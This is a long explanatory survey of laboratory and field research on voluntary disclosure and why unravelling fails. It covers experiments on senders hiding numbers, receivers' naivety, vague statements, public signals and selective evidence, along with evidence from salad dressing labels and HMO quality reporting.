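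The figures below come from the 2018 revision of a working paper that Jin, Luca and Martin first circulated in 2015. Those repeated in the published article's online appendix are the same.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
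| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Average number behind a blank | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after a blank | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Unravelling began with the highest numbers, as the theory predicts, but was incomplete. Across all three groups, senders reported more than 90% of 4s and 5s and more than 80% of 3s, but only 44.5% of 2s. The theory allows any reporting rate for 1s.

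A sender with a 2 had a good reason to stay silent. If she reported it and the receiver guessed 2, she earned 17. Without feedback, receivers who saw a blank guessed about 2.25 on average. If they had split evenly between 2 and 2.5, she would have earned an average of 27 by staying silent. A sender with a 3 did better by reporting, which earned her 57 if the receiver guessed 3. The advantage of hiding a 2 was smaller than these figures suggest, because receivers who saw a 2 guessed about 0.2 too high on average.

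The receivers were right not to guess 1. Judging by the reporting rates in the group with fixed roles, about half of silent senders had a 1, a third had a 2 and the rest had a higher number. Against these senders the best guess was 1.5. Guessing 2 would have earned almost as much, guessing 1 about 3 units less, and guessing 3, the average of all five numbers, about 21 units less.

### What receivers had in mind

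Receivers might guess too high because they misjudge who stays silent, or because they are confused, cautious or kind to the sender. After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked everyone what they thought the other side had been doing.

In the two groups without feedback, senders estimated the average guess after a blank at 2.27 and 2.14, close to the actual averages of 2.24 and 2.28. In more than 85% of their decisions, they reported a number above the guess they said they expected or hid a number below it.

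Without feedback, receivers thought that 27% or 28% of senders with a 2 had reported it, when the true figure was 42% or 43%. They also underestimated how often senders reported a 3. A receiver with these beliefs expects more 2s and 3s among the unreported numbers than there are, so guessing too high can be a sensible response to a wrong belief. Many of these receivers had hidden low numbers and reported high ones when they played the sender in other rounds, so they reasoned better about how a receiver would guess than about why a sender stayed silent.

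Jin and colleagues then estimated how naive the receivers were. They treated each receiver's belief as a blend of the correct belief about which numbers senders hid and the fully naive belief that all five numbers remain equally likely after a blank. In the group with fixed roles, the naive belief made up between 4% and 59% of the blend. The range is wide because people could guess only in half units, and many blends make 2 the best guess. With feedback, the range was 0.1% to 14%.

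Estimated one by one, most receivers came close to either seeing through silence or reading nothing into it. The average guess of 2.25 therefore reflects a mixture of these two groups more than a population that is slightly credulous.

The other explanations account for little. Some receivers were confused, since they sometimes guessed wrongly even when they could see the number, but in the model confusion accounted for 5% to 11% of guesses after excluding the few receivers who made this mistake most of the time. Kindness might matter because a sender with a 1 loses 29 units when the receiver guesses correctly. To test this, Jin and colleagues had 26 people in New York guess again with a computer as the sender, so that nobody else's earnings were at stake. The average guess rose slightly instead of falling, though the group was too small to draw a conclusion from the difference. Caution raises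 the best guess because a middling guess is never very far off, but in their calculation a markedly cautious receiver should guess only 1.67, compared with 1.62 for a neutral one.

The receivers were not just careless either. In one extra task, people faced a past opponent's decision again for ten times the money. Senders came closer to the best choice than they had for small stakes, but receivers fell short by about as much as before.

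The result held up when Jin and colleagues changed the laboratory and the game. Among 212 people at New York University, receivers overestimated the hidden number by 0.45, compared with 0.48 in the same arrangement at Harvard. Using ten possible numbers instead of five lengthened the chain of reasoning but did not make disclosure stop earlier. Senders reported 41% of 3s, 71% of 4s and almost all of the highest numbers. The average number behind a blank was 2.6 and the average guess was 3.4. Relative to the scale, which was twice as long, that gap of 0.8 was about the same as before.

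### Learning from one's own mistakes

The averages over 45 rounds hide most of the effect of feedback.

| | Guess after a blank, rounds 1–15 | True number, rounds 1–15 | Guess after a blank, rounds 31–45 | True number, rounds 31–45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles, no feedback | 2.33 | 1.81 | 2.18 | 1.59 |
| Changing roles, no feedback | 2.46 | 1.88 | 2.09 | 1.67 |
| Changing roles, feedback | 2.19 | 1.90 | 1.50 | 1.46 |

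Receivers who saw the true number after each round ended up guessing almost exactly right, while those who did not were still guessing 0.4 to 0.6 too high in the last fifteen rounds. With feedback, receivers who had guessed too high usually guessed lower the next time they saw a blank. Senders responded by reporting their 2s more and more often, since a silent sender loses 6 units when the receiver guesses 1.5, while a sender who reports a 2 still earns 17. This resembles the rounds of unravelling in the textbook story, except that people learned from their mistakes instead of thinking ahead.

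General information did not work as well. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed participants in both groups with changing roles how often senders in their session had reported and hidden each number. Participants could have worked out the average number behind a blank from these counts. Neither the guesses nor the reporting rates changed significantly in the next five rounds, and if anything the guesses rose.

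Jin and colleagues use this to distinguish products whose quality buyers discover after purchase from those whose quality they don't. Someone who buys a cereal soon finds out whether it is crunchy, and can learn what it means when a package leaves this out. But a diner may eat at a restaurant a hundred times without finding out how clean the kitchen is, and so learn nothing about restaurants that hide their inspection results.

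### How many steps people take

Receivers' naivety cannot fully explain why unravelling fails, because it also fails in experiments with no human receivers. In one by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015), workers decided whether to reveal their productivity at a cost, while a computer played the employers and paid every silent worker the average productivity of the silent group. Slightly more than half of the workers revealed, compared with a predicted 83.3%. According to Benndorf and colleagues, workers who needed more steps of reasoning were less likely to reveal.

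Their 2025 paper builds on this with level-k, a theory of limited depth of reasoning. A level-0 person does not think strategically and may, for example, stick with whatever she was already doing. A level-1 person chooses the best response to a world of level-0 people, a level-2 person chooses the best response to a world of level-1 people, and so on. Full unravelling requires people at high levels.

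In the 2025 experiment, six workers have productivities of 607, 582, 551, 510, 448 and 200, and all of them know these figures. If nobody reveals, each earns the average of 483. Revealing costs 100, so at first only the top worker gains by doing it, earning 507. Once she reveals, the average of the other five falls to 458, so the second worker also gains by revealing, and so on. The fifth worker's best response depends on four others having reasoned correctly.

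The table compares these steps with what people did. The share of people who reason far enough comes from an earlier experiment, in which the same researchers asked participants what they would do in each of the six positions.

| Productivity | Earnings if she reveals | Earnings if she stays silent after all better workers reveal | Level she needs | People at that level or above | Workers who revealed |
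|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 607 | 507 | 483 | 1 | 82% | 73% |
| 582 | 482 | 458 | 2 | 69% | 91% |
| 551 | 451 | 427 | 3 | 45% | 64% |
| 510 | 410 | 386 | 4 | 25% | 45% |
| 448 | 348 | 324 | 5 | 7% | 0% |

Each worker in the table gains about 24 from revealing at her turn, so smaller gains do not explain why the lower workers held back. The last column is based on only eleven people per row, which may be why it is uneven at the top. Still, people revealed more often than the level-k model predicts, though the decline follows the predicted pattern.

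Benndorf and colleagues then made the reasoning easier in two ways. First, they lowered the cost of revealing to 28. The top three workers then gained by revealing even if nobody else did, and the next two had to think only one step further. (The fourth worker just missed being in the first group, since she would earn 482 by revealing and 483 by staying silent.) Second, they let people see each other's choices. Everyone had five minutes to decide and could switch as often as they liked, with only the final choice counting. In half of the groups, the screen showed what all six workers were currently choosing and what each option would pay, so nobody in those groups had to predict what the others would do.

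| | Choices hidden | Choices visible |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 100: top five workers who revealed | 55% | 67% |
| Cost 100: groups in which all five revealed | 0% | 42% |
| Cost 28: top five workers who revealed | 78% | 95% |
| Cost 28: groups in which all five revealed | 30% | 73% |

Lower costs had a statistically significant effect, and visible choices a weaker one. Unravelling was almost complete only with both.

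Making choices visible was not enough by itself, because the chain of disclosure breaks when someone ignores her incentives. If the top worker does not reveal at a cost of 100, the second is right to stay silent, and so is everyone below her, however well they reason. In the earlier experiment, 18% of people were at level 0, and a random group of six will often include at least one of them. At a cost of 28, no single person can block the others, because three of them have a reason to go first.

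In the groups with visible choices and a cost of 100, workers tended to start revealing in the order the unravelling argument predicts. When nobody was revealing, the next person to switch was the top worker in 56% of cases. When only she was revealing, the next to switch was the second worker in 53% of cases. At each later step, the worker predicted to move next did so between 53% and 61% of the time. Groups did not always keep unravelling, and the typical group returned to nobody revealing several times. When people could not see each other's choices, their final decisions came in no clear order. The rounds in the textbook argument therefore describe fairly well what people do when they can watch one another, but people who can't must work through the rounds in their heads, which is demanding.

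### Advice and a familiar setting

In *Naivety about hidden information*, Montero and Sheth (2019) tested at the University of Nottingham whether receivers do better when they can talk to someone or when the task resembles something from their own lives. They used the five numbers and the payments from the experiment by Jin and colleagues, without feedback, but paired each sender with two receivers and ran 30 rounds. They also asked about beliefs after every five rounds and paid for accurate answers.

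One version was the plain game. In another, the two receivers had a minute to chat online before each guessed alone. In the third, the number was presented as a restaurant's hygiene rating, and the sender, as the owner, could display it on the door or leave it off. The students knew such ratings from British restaurants.

| | Plain | With chat | Hygiene ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 3 | 63% | 69% | 63% |
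| Senders who reported a 2 | 27% | 33% | 32% |
| Average number behind a blank | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| Average guess after a blank | 2.26 | 2.23 | 2.19 |

Neither change made a significant difference. Talking may have done so little because only 70 of the 2,302 chat messages contained anything like the reasoning behind unravelling, for instance "He'd definitely reveal if its 3, 4, 5". Pairs that wrote more such messages did guess lower. Most of the talk was about which number to enter or had nothing to do with the game. Montero and Sheth add that a receiver who never learns the true number cannot check a good argument when he hears one. Advice is known to help with puzzles whose solution is obvious once someone points it out, but the solution to this one is not obvious even then.

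The hygiene setting lowered the average guess that senders expected after a blank to 1.89, against 2.29 in the plain game. This gave them more reason to report a 2, but they reported hardly any more 2s.

### When the worst is bad news about oneself

In all of these games, the receiver does not care whether the number is high or low, but real buyers often have such preferences. A customer may want to believe that his coffee is ethically produced, and he would have to give up that belief if he assumed the worst about a vague label. Hagenbach and Saucet (2022), in *Motivated Skepticism*, tested whether such wishes make people less skeptical.

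The 464 participants, from a subject pool in Berlin, began with a test of 15 intelligence puzzles. In half of the sessions, the secret number was the receiver's rank in that test among five people, with 1 as the best. In the other half, it was a meaningless rank. The sender knew the number but not what it stood for, so she had no reason to spare anyone's feelings. She could state the number exactly or give a range that included it, such as "1, 2 or 3".

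Hagenbach and Saucet also varied what the sender wanted. Some senders earned more when the receiver guessed a low number, meaning a good rank. A skeptical receiver who hears "1, 2 or 3" from such a sender concludes that he ranked third, which is painful to believe. Other senders earned more when the receiver guessed a high number, and a skeptical receiver who hears the same message from one of them concludes that he ranked first.

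Each receiver played ten games without feedback. Hagenbach and Saucet scored his guesses on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the fully skeptical guess and 0 is the least skeptical guess the message allowed. If a sender who wanted a low guess sent "1, 2 or 3", a guess of 3 scores 1 and a guess of 2 scores one half.

Receivers were significantly less skeptical when skepticism implied that they had done badly in the test than in the neutral game, where the same numbers meant nothing. They were not significantly more skeptical when skepticism implied that they had done well. Hagenbach and Saucet, who kept both findings in the version they published in 2025, suggest that receivers in the neutral game may already have been about as skeptical as they could be, in which case a flattering conclusion could not have made them more so.

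In the flattering case, receivers inferred their own rank in an intelligence test from a stranger's vague message about as well as they inferred a meaningless number, so the subject was not too hard or too distracting. People could make the inference but made it less often when they would not like the answer. Ability still played a part, since receivers who solved more puzzles were also more skeptical. Overconfidence does not explain the result, because Hagenbach and Saucet had asked people how well they thought they had done, and the lack of skepticism did not come from the confident ones.

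A seller who tells buyers what they would like to hear can thus expect them to be less skeptical when she stays silent. This is a problem for unravelling, because the qualities sellers most want to be vague about are often those buyers would most like to believe in.

### Whose fault it is

The experiments of Benndorf and colleagues show that sellers can stop unravelling by themselves, since the workers played the seller's role and the computerised employers never overpaid anyone. But the workers had to pay to reveal and had to predict what five other workers would do. In the game with five numbers, a sender only has to predict one guess, and it is harder to tell how much senders and receivers each contribute to the failure of unravelling.

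A rough division is still possible. Full unravelling would bring the guess after a blank down to 1, but the actual guess was about 2.25 both at Harvard (fixed roles, no feedback) and in Nottingham (the plain game). Part of the difference arose because senders with a 2 stayed silent, which was the right choice given how receivers guessed, so this part is due to the receivers. Another part is the senders' own mistake, since some hid a 3, 4 or 5 when they would have earned more by reporting it. The rest arose because receivers overestimated, on average, the numbers that silent senders actually held. The table gives each part, calculated from the reporting rates with all five numbers equally likely.

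| | Harvard | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| Average number behind a blank if only 1s and 2s were hidden | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| Average number behind a blank, all senders | 1.71 | 2.03 |
| Average guess after a blank | 2.24 | 2.26 |
| Share of the gap due to senders' own mistakes | 25% | 47% |

In the Harvard experiment, receivers account for about three quarters of the failure to unravel, either directly or through senders who took advantage of them. In the Nottingham experiment, they account for closer to half. Montero and Sheth concluded that senders were partly to blame and behaved at least as noisily as receivers. Even when a sender's stated belief implied that she should report, she did so only about three times in four.

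The two groups of receivers made almost the same guesses, although the undisclosed numbers were clearly higher in Nottingham. Without feedback, the receivers could not tell which kind of sender they faced.

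## Laboratory tests that change the rules of disclosure

In the game with five numbers, the sender always knows the number, can prove it exactly and wants the highest guess she can get, and the receiver has no other information. Other experiments drop one of these conditions at a time. Without some of them, the theory no longer predicts full disclosure, so people can reveal more than it predicts as well as less.

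### Two numbers instead of one

Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, gave the sender a second number that she could report. At the University of Maryland, 120 students played 50 rounds in fixed roles, without feedback. Half played the usual game, except that receivers could guess only whole numbers. In the other half, each sender had two independent numbers from 1 to 5 and could report both, one or neither, and the receiver guessed each of them.

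In theory, the second number should not increase disclosure, and a sender who reports only one number should be hiding a 1. But Farina and Leccese suspected that the second number would help receivers reason, because a 4 next to a blank makes it obvious that the sender chose what to show.

| | One number | Two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 6% | 16% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 29% | 51% |
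| Senders who reported a 3 | 73% | 77% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 92% | 91% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 95% | 93% |
| Average guess after a blank | 2.25 | 2.58 |

Senders reported more of their low numbers, but receivers became no more skeptical, and their guesses after a blank rose. The senders had expected receivers to guess 1.97 on average if both numbers were missing and only 1.75 if just one was, so they were responding to skepticism that did not exist. A sender with a 2 would have earned more on average by hiding it.

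Senders reported exactly one of their numbers in more than a third of rounds. In 87% of those cases they hid the lower one, or one of two equal numbers. About half of the numbers they hid in this way were higher than 1, contrary to the theory.

Farina and Leccese contrast this with an experiment by Sheth, in which two senders competed for the same receiver. Senders disclosed more there too. They expected receivers to deal more often with whoever disclosed, but not to be more skeptical.

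### A ban on vague statements

In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, unravelling happens even if the seller can be as vague as she likes, because a skeptical buyer takes "at least six apples" to mean six. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, tested whether a ban on vagueness helps when some receivers are not skeptical. In Munich, 158 people played 15 rounds in which a sender knew a number from 0 to 5 and a receiver guessed it. After each round, they learned the true number and the guess. In the precise version, the sender could state her number or say nothing. In the flexible version, she could also give a range that included it, such as "2 to 5".

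The predictions come from a model by Jeanne Hagenbach and Frédéric Koessler in which a share n of receivers is naive. A naive receiver guesses the middle of any range he hears, and 2.5 if he hears nothing. In the flexible version, a sender with a 2 does best to say "2 to 5". A sophisticated receiver still guesses 2, but a naive one guesses 3.5. Senders with different numbers give different ranges, so sophisticated receivers learn every number.

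In the precise version, the sender has to choose between her true number and silence. Suppose that everyone with a number up to h stays silent. Sophisticated receivers then guess h/2, and h must satisfy

h ≤ 2.5n + (1 − n)h/2 ≤ h + 1.

The middle term is the average guess after silence. It must be high enough that the sender with h stays silent and low enough that the sender with the next higher number discloses. If hardly any receivers are naive, only senders with a 0 stay silent. If half are naive, senders with a 1 also stay silent, and if more than three quarters are, so do senders with a 2.

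The ban therefore makes sophisticated receivers worse off, because they can no longer tell the silent senders apart, but it protects naive receivers from exaggeration by everyone who discloses. Deversi and colleagues prove that the second effect is larger on average, whatever the share of naive receivers. If 43% are naive, as in their experiment, the average squared error in the model is 0.99 if vague statements are allowed and 0.66 if they are banned.

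| Sender's number | Predicted range in the flexible version | Naive guess after that range | Disclosed in the precise version, rounds 1–5 | Disclosed in the precise version, rounds 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.5 | 6% | 5% |
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 2 to 5 | 3.5 | 21% | 67% |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 4 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 4 to 5 | 4.5 | 84% | 93% |
| 5 | exactly 5 | 5 | 71% | 93% |

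Senders in the flexible version behaved much as predicted. From the first rounds, those with a 3, 4 or 5 most often sent the message in the table, and those with a 2 soon did the same. Only senders with a 1 more often said nothing. Some receivers guessed the bottom of the range, and the others guessed the middle.

Senders disclosed something 75% of the time in the flexible version and 52% of the time in the precise one. The ban reduced the average error of naive receivers by about 0.25. Across all receivers the reduction was only 0.06, which is not statistically significant. In the 70% of cases where the sender followed the theory, it was 0.16 and significant. Deversi and colleagues chose this last comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence. They chose it because a few senders had made the costly mistake of hiding a 5, 11 times in the precise version and once in the flexible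 one.

With feedback, receivers also became more skeptical. In the flexible version, their average guess after silence or a vague statement fell from 32% of the way up the possible range in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five, which was still too high.

Deversi and colleagues argue that a ban on vagueness is sometimes easier to enforce than a duty to disclose, because a regulator can see a vague statement but may not be able to tell whether a silent firm had any information. The German product tester Stiftung Warentest already has such a rule. It gives products an exact mark and a verdict such as "very good", and firms may not advertise the verdict without the mark.

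### Senders who want to pass for one another

Hagenbach and Perez (2018), in *Communication with evidence in the lab*, change what senders want. They represent each game by a graph that shows which types of sender would like to pass for which others. Some graphs contain a cycle, as with the two Sallys, who each wanted the job meant for the other. Senders could disclose fully or partly.

Senders disclosed everything when their interests matched the receiver's and were vague otherwise. Receivers did better in games without a cycle, and senders did better in games with one. This fits the theory, because without a cycle the receiver can always find a worst-case type to suspect.

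Hagenbach and Perez find that their data largely fit a simpler model that does not assume equilibrium, in which people drop any strategy that is obviously worse than another and assume that others do the same. In the game with five numbers, this reasoning leads to unravelling from the top down. With the two Sallys, the reasoning cannot begin, because neither can lose by staying silent, so Rayco cannot rule out either type.

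### Senders who may know nothing

In Dye's model, the seller may have no information, so silence is less suspicious. Outside the laboratory, this effect would be hard to distinguish from naivety, as an example with the five numbers shows. Suppose that half of senders have no number to report and everyone reasons perfectly. If informed senders hide a 1 or a 2 and report the rest, the average number behind a blank is 2.57, so they are right to hide a 2 and report a 3.

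Senders behaved roughly that way in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, where every sender had a number. In the group with fixed roles, receivers guessed 2.24 on average after a blank. A perfectly rational receiver would also have guessed 2.24 if he had believed that 28% of senders had nothing to report.

In 1991, Ronald King and David Wallin tested a disclosure game in which buyers did not know how much information the seller had. John Dickhaut and colleagues tested another in 2003. Farina and Leccese describe the results as broadly in line with the theory. Deversi and colleagues note that these experiments used auctions with several buyers, so the participants' behavior could have other explanations.

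### A public signal

Buyers often have some rough information, such as a rating or a review. If everyone were rational and disclosure were free, this information would make no difference, because the seller would disclose everything anyway. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, show that it can matter when receivers are partly naive, because it changes what they infer from silence.

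The example with qualities from 0 to 100 shows how this can happen. Suppose that half of receivers are naive, and that sender and receivers all see a public signal of 90 before she decides what to disclose. With probability r the signal is the true quality, and otherwise it is a random number. A naive receiver who hears nothing relies on the signal and ignores the silence, so he guesses

M = 90r + 50(1 − r).

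Let t be the disclosure threshold. A sophisticated receiver knows that a sender with quality 90 would have disclosed it, so he concludes that the signal is wrong and guesses t/2. The sender at the threshold does equally well whether or not she discloses, so t equals the average of the naive and sophisticated receivers' guesses, which gives t = 2M/3. If the share of naive receivers is n instead of one half, the threshold is 2nM/(1 + n). With no naive receivers, the threshold is zero whatever the signal, which is full unravelling.

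| Chance that the signal of 90 is right | Naive guess after silence | Disclosure threshold | Average squared error of all receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 33 | 216 |
| 25% | 60 | 40 | 280 |
| 50% | 70 | 47 | 296 |
| 75% | 80 | 53 | 221 |
| 90% | 86 | 57 | 110 |

As the signal becomes more reliable, naive receivers think more highly of senders who stay silent, and more senders with poor products can profit from staying silent. The error in each such case grows, but there are fewer such cases because the signal is wrong less often. Together, these effects make the average error largest when the signal is right a little less than half of the time. A signal that is right less than about three quarters of the time leaves receivers worse informed than no signal would.

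Chen and Jin derive their own threshold, which also includes unravelling as a special case, and test it in an experiment that varies how closely the signal follows the sender's information. Senders disclosed less as the signal became more favourable, and when they stayed silent, receivers' guesses rose toward the signal. They find that the most information is lost at intermediate correlation, where the signal is strong enough to shift beliefs but too noisy to replace disclosure. Outside information also led Quigley and Walther's banks to disclose less, but that was because disclosure was costly, and investors were fully rational.

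Jin warned regulators in the summary of a lecture announced in Renmin University of China's *思想者系列讲座第16期* (2026) that the market may become less transparent if they require only the publication of something correlated with the hidden information they are worried about.

### Choosing what to show

A receiver who sees one good result needs to know how many others the sender could have shown. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) based the experiment in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* on Milgrom's salesman, who can report only some of the data. A computer picks a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. The urns contain balls marked A, B, C and D in different proportions.

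| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The sender sees the colour of the urn and N balls drawn from it, and may show the receiver up to K of the balls. The receiver then states how likely it is, from 0% to 100%, that the urn is red. She earns more the higher his figure is, and he earns more the more accurate it is. K was 1 or 3, and N was equal to K, 10 or 50, giving six versions of the game. The 414 students, at Columbia and New York University, each played one version for 30 rounds in a fixed role. After each round, they saw everything that had happened in it. The results below are from the last 15 rounds.

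In equilibrium, the sender shows her K best balls, though she may leave out a D. If she has drawn only one ball and shows an A, the chance that the urn is red is 82%. The chance falls to 60% if the A is the best of ten balls, and to 50% if it is the best of fifty, because almost every sender with fifty balls has an A.

A larger N can also make the evidence more informative. With one draw, a B raises the chance of a red urn slightly, to 56%. If a B is the best of ten balls, that chance is below 1%, because a red urn almost always yields an A in ten draws. The effect is stronger when K is 3. In ten draws, a red urn yields at least three As 90% of the time and a yellow urn only 7% of the time, so a sender who shows three As almost certainly has a red urn. But in fifty draws, a yellow urn also yields at least three As 89% of the time, so three As are weak evidence again.

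Farina and colleagues measure information by the correlation between the colour of the urn and the receiver's figure, which is 0 if he learns nothing and 1 if he always knows the colour. To measure how much senders reveal, they calculate what the correlation would have been if every receiver had drawn the best possible conclusions from senders' behaviour.

| | N equal to K | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
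| K = 1, predicted | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| K = 1, sent | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| K = 1, received | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| K = 3, predicted | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| K = 3, sent | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| K = 3, received | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

The information that senders conveyed changed in the predicted direction in every comparison, although some changes were too small to be statistically significant. Senders with one ball showed it 66% of the time, but would have shown it 78% of the time if they had hidden only D's. Senders with ten or fifty balls showed 95% to 100% of the balls they were allowed to show, and picked the best ones. Over half of senders followed the equilibrium strategy exactly in at least 80% of rounds.

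Senders also conveyed more than predicted, especially when N was 50. Farina and colleagues trace this to a minority they call "deception averse", who showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed their worst when it was yellow. With K at 3 and N at 50, they made up 17% of senders and earned 51 points per round, compared with 65 for those who played close to the equilibrium. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, since they chose well whenever the urn was red. The game did not allow lying, but they seem to have been unwilling to mislead the receiver even with genuine evidence.

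Such senders may explain why experiments usually find that people reveal more than the theory predicts in cheap talk but less in disclosure. In the usual disclosure game, the theory predicts that the receiver learns everything, so people cannot reveal more than predicted.

Receivers were more skeptical when the sender had more to choose from. After seeing a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average if she had drawn one ball, which is exactly right, and at 64% if she had drawn fifty, which is still too high. Receivers who saw one ball chosen from ten or fifty gave estimates 10 to 12 points above the best response to the senders they actually faced. Those who saw nothing from a sender with one ball were also 10 points too high, so receivers misjudged selected evidence about as badly as silence. Selection did more harm overall because receivers encountered it in nearly every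 round with ten or fifty balls, but encountered complete silence in only a third of rounds with one.

A law requiring senders to show K balls would therefore do little when N is large, since they already show that many. When N equals K, it would force senders to reveal bad balls, but it would also force a deception-averse sender with a yellow urn to show a misleading A she would rather withhold. Farina and colleagues simulated such a law for the version with one ball. The correlation stayed at 0.32 if receivers made the same mistakes as before, and rose only to 0.34 if they responded correctly on average.

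Rules against selection can also reduce information. If the regulator names the items that a sender must report, she has fewer to choose from, and with K at 3, cutting N from 10 to 3 would leave receivers with less information. Letting her show three balls instead of one raised the correlation that receivers achieved from 0.26 to 0.62 when N was 10. It did not help when N was 50, where the correlation was 0.23 with one ball and 0.15 with three, a difference that was not statistically significant.

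### Promises and proof

A sender's ability to commit should reduce the information she conveys if she can prove what she says and increase it if she cannot. In the earlier example, where 30% of products are good, a seller who can commit chooses a test that every good product and three in seven bad ones pass. The correlation between quality and the buyer's decision is then 0.53. Without commitment, it is 1 if quality is verifiable and 0 if it is not, so commitment should bring both cases to 0.53.

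Suppose the seller's promise to follow her rule binds her only with a certain probability, and otherwise she can say whatever suits her once she knows the quality. A bad seller who is not bound will always claim the good result. The buyer will still buy after a good result as long as no more than three in seven bad sellers claim one, so a promise that binds at least four times in seven is as good as a perfect one.

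In an experiment published in 2022, Guillaume Fréchette, Alessandro Lizzeri and Jacopo Perego varied the strength of the sender's commitment and whether her messages were verifiable. In slides on the results, Fréchette (2017) reports that stronger commitment reduced overall information when messages were verifiable and increased it when they were not. Senders worked out how to exploit commitment, and receivers how to react. When receivers demanded stronger evidence before acting, senders provided it, as theory also predicts. If the buyer in the example wanted to be 75% sure instead of 50%, the seller could let at most one in seven bad products pass.

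Participants conveyed more information than the theory predicts when it was verifiable and less when it was not. With verifiable messages, they could exceed the prediction only when the sender had enough commitment to hide something, because otherwise the theory predicts full disclosure.

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) found in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* that evidence also helps receivers when they can check only part of a message. In their experiment, the sender made a statement about two things. The receiver could check neither in one version, one of the receiver's choice in another, and one chosen by the sender in the third.

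### Which predictions hold

The theory with fully rational players correctly predicted the direction in which people's behaviour shifted when a change of rules altered what a rational sender would disclose. This was true of having more evidence to choose from, a firmer promise and a cycle of envy, although the predicted amounts were often wrong.

The unravelling theory does less well when it predicts that a change will have no effect. In theory, when disclosure is free and verifiable, rational receivers learn everything, even if senders may be vague or there is a public signal. In the experiments, allowing vagueness and adding a public signal both affected what senders disclosed. Adding naive receivers, who take what they see at face value, can repair the theory here. Chen and Jin start from that assumption, as do Deversi and colleagues. Farina and colleagues show that a constant proportion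 of naive receivers across versions of their game accounts for the pattern of errors they found. The assumption works best over short periods, because receivers with feedback become less naive as they play.

Senders with two numbers disclosed more of the low ones than senders with one number did. Receivers' naivety does not explain the difference, because receivers were no harder to fool than in the one-number game. The senders with two numbers earned less than they could have because they expected receivers to be more skeptical than they were.

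## Evidence from real markets

Outside the laboratory, researchers often see only which firms disclose, and several motives can produce the same pattern.

Suppose that every certificate on display for the product worth between 0 and 100 shows a quality above 40. Certificates may cost 20, so that sellers below 40 do better by staying silent. They may instead be free, but four sellers in nine do not have one. Or every seller may have a free certificate, but two thirds of buyers are naive and pay 50 for a product without one, while the others pay 20. A silent seller then gets 40 on average, so only sellers above 40 gain by disclosing.

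| | Certificate costs 20 | Four sellers in nine have no certificate | Two thirds of buyers are naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality disclosed | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Average price of a silent seller's product | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Average quality of a silent seller's product | 20 | 40 | 20 |

Buyers overpay for silent products on average only in the last case. To detect naive buyers, a researcher therefore needs to know both what buyers paid and what silent firms were hiding. A law that makes every firm disclose can reveal what they were hiding. But a drop in sales of the worst products after such a law is weak evidence of naive buyers, because buyers overpay for a silent product of quality 0 in all three cases, however well they reason.

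### Salad dressing

American food makers could choose whether to print nutritional information until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 made labels compulsory for most products. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios 2000) uses labels and supermarket scanner data to compare salad dressings before and after the change.

Before nutrition labels became compulsory, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings did not. Unravelling had started with the leanest dressings and then stopped. The unlabelled dressings still differed widely in fat content, so the makers of the leaner ones were letting shoppers confuse their products with the fattest. Sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly after the law took effect.

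A manufacturer can have its own recipe analysed, so ignorance of the fat content is unlikely to explain a missing label. Mathios also describes voluntary labelling as cheap and credible. The remaining explanations concern the buyers, but the fall in sales of the fattest dressings does not show that they were naive. A fall in demand for the unlabelled dressings as a group would be better evidence of that. Shoppers may also disagree about what makes a good dressing. If some of them buy it for its richness, a label that reveals a middling amount of fat may attract nobody, and the maker loses nothing by leaving it off.

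### Health insurers

Health maintenance organisations (HMOs) are American insurers that generally cover care only from doctors who have contracts with them. In *Competition and disclosure incentives*, Jin (2005) studied which HMOs disclosed their quality between 1991 and 1998 through the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), an independent non-profit.

An HMO could disclose its quality in two main ways. It could apply for accreditation, which cost $10,000 in fees and another $20,000 to $90,000 in preparation. NCQA published the result even if it turned the applicant down. From 1996, an HMO could also let NCQA publish, at no charge, its scores on measures such as breast cancer screening and child immunisation, along with the results of a member survey.

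| Year | Operating HMOs | Applied for or held accreditation | Published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 568 | 3% | not yet available |
| 1994 | 550 | 26% | not yet available |
| 1996 | 631 | 36% | 24% |
| 1998 | 647 | 36% | 27% |

Cost mattered to some extent. Larger and older HMOs, which can spread the expense or already have the information systems, disclosed more often. But fewer HMOs published their scores than sought accreditation, which cost more. Dranove and Jin add that some HMOs sent NCQA their scores and told it not to publish them under their names. Those HMOs had already paid to collect the data and knew the results, so neither cost nor ignorance explains why they didn't disclose their scores.

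*Information and Consumer Choice* (Jin and Sorensen, 2005) uses these unpublished ratings. HMOs that published had better scores on average, but some silent HMOs scored better than some that disclosed. A single disclosure cost that everybody knows would not produce this overlap. Other researchers found that HMOs with poor scores were more likely to have stopped publishing a year later, a finding publicised by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance.

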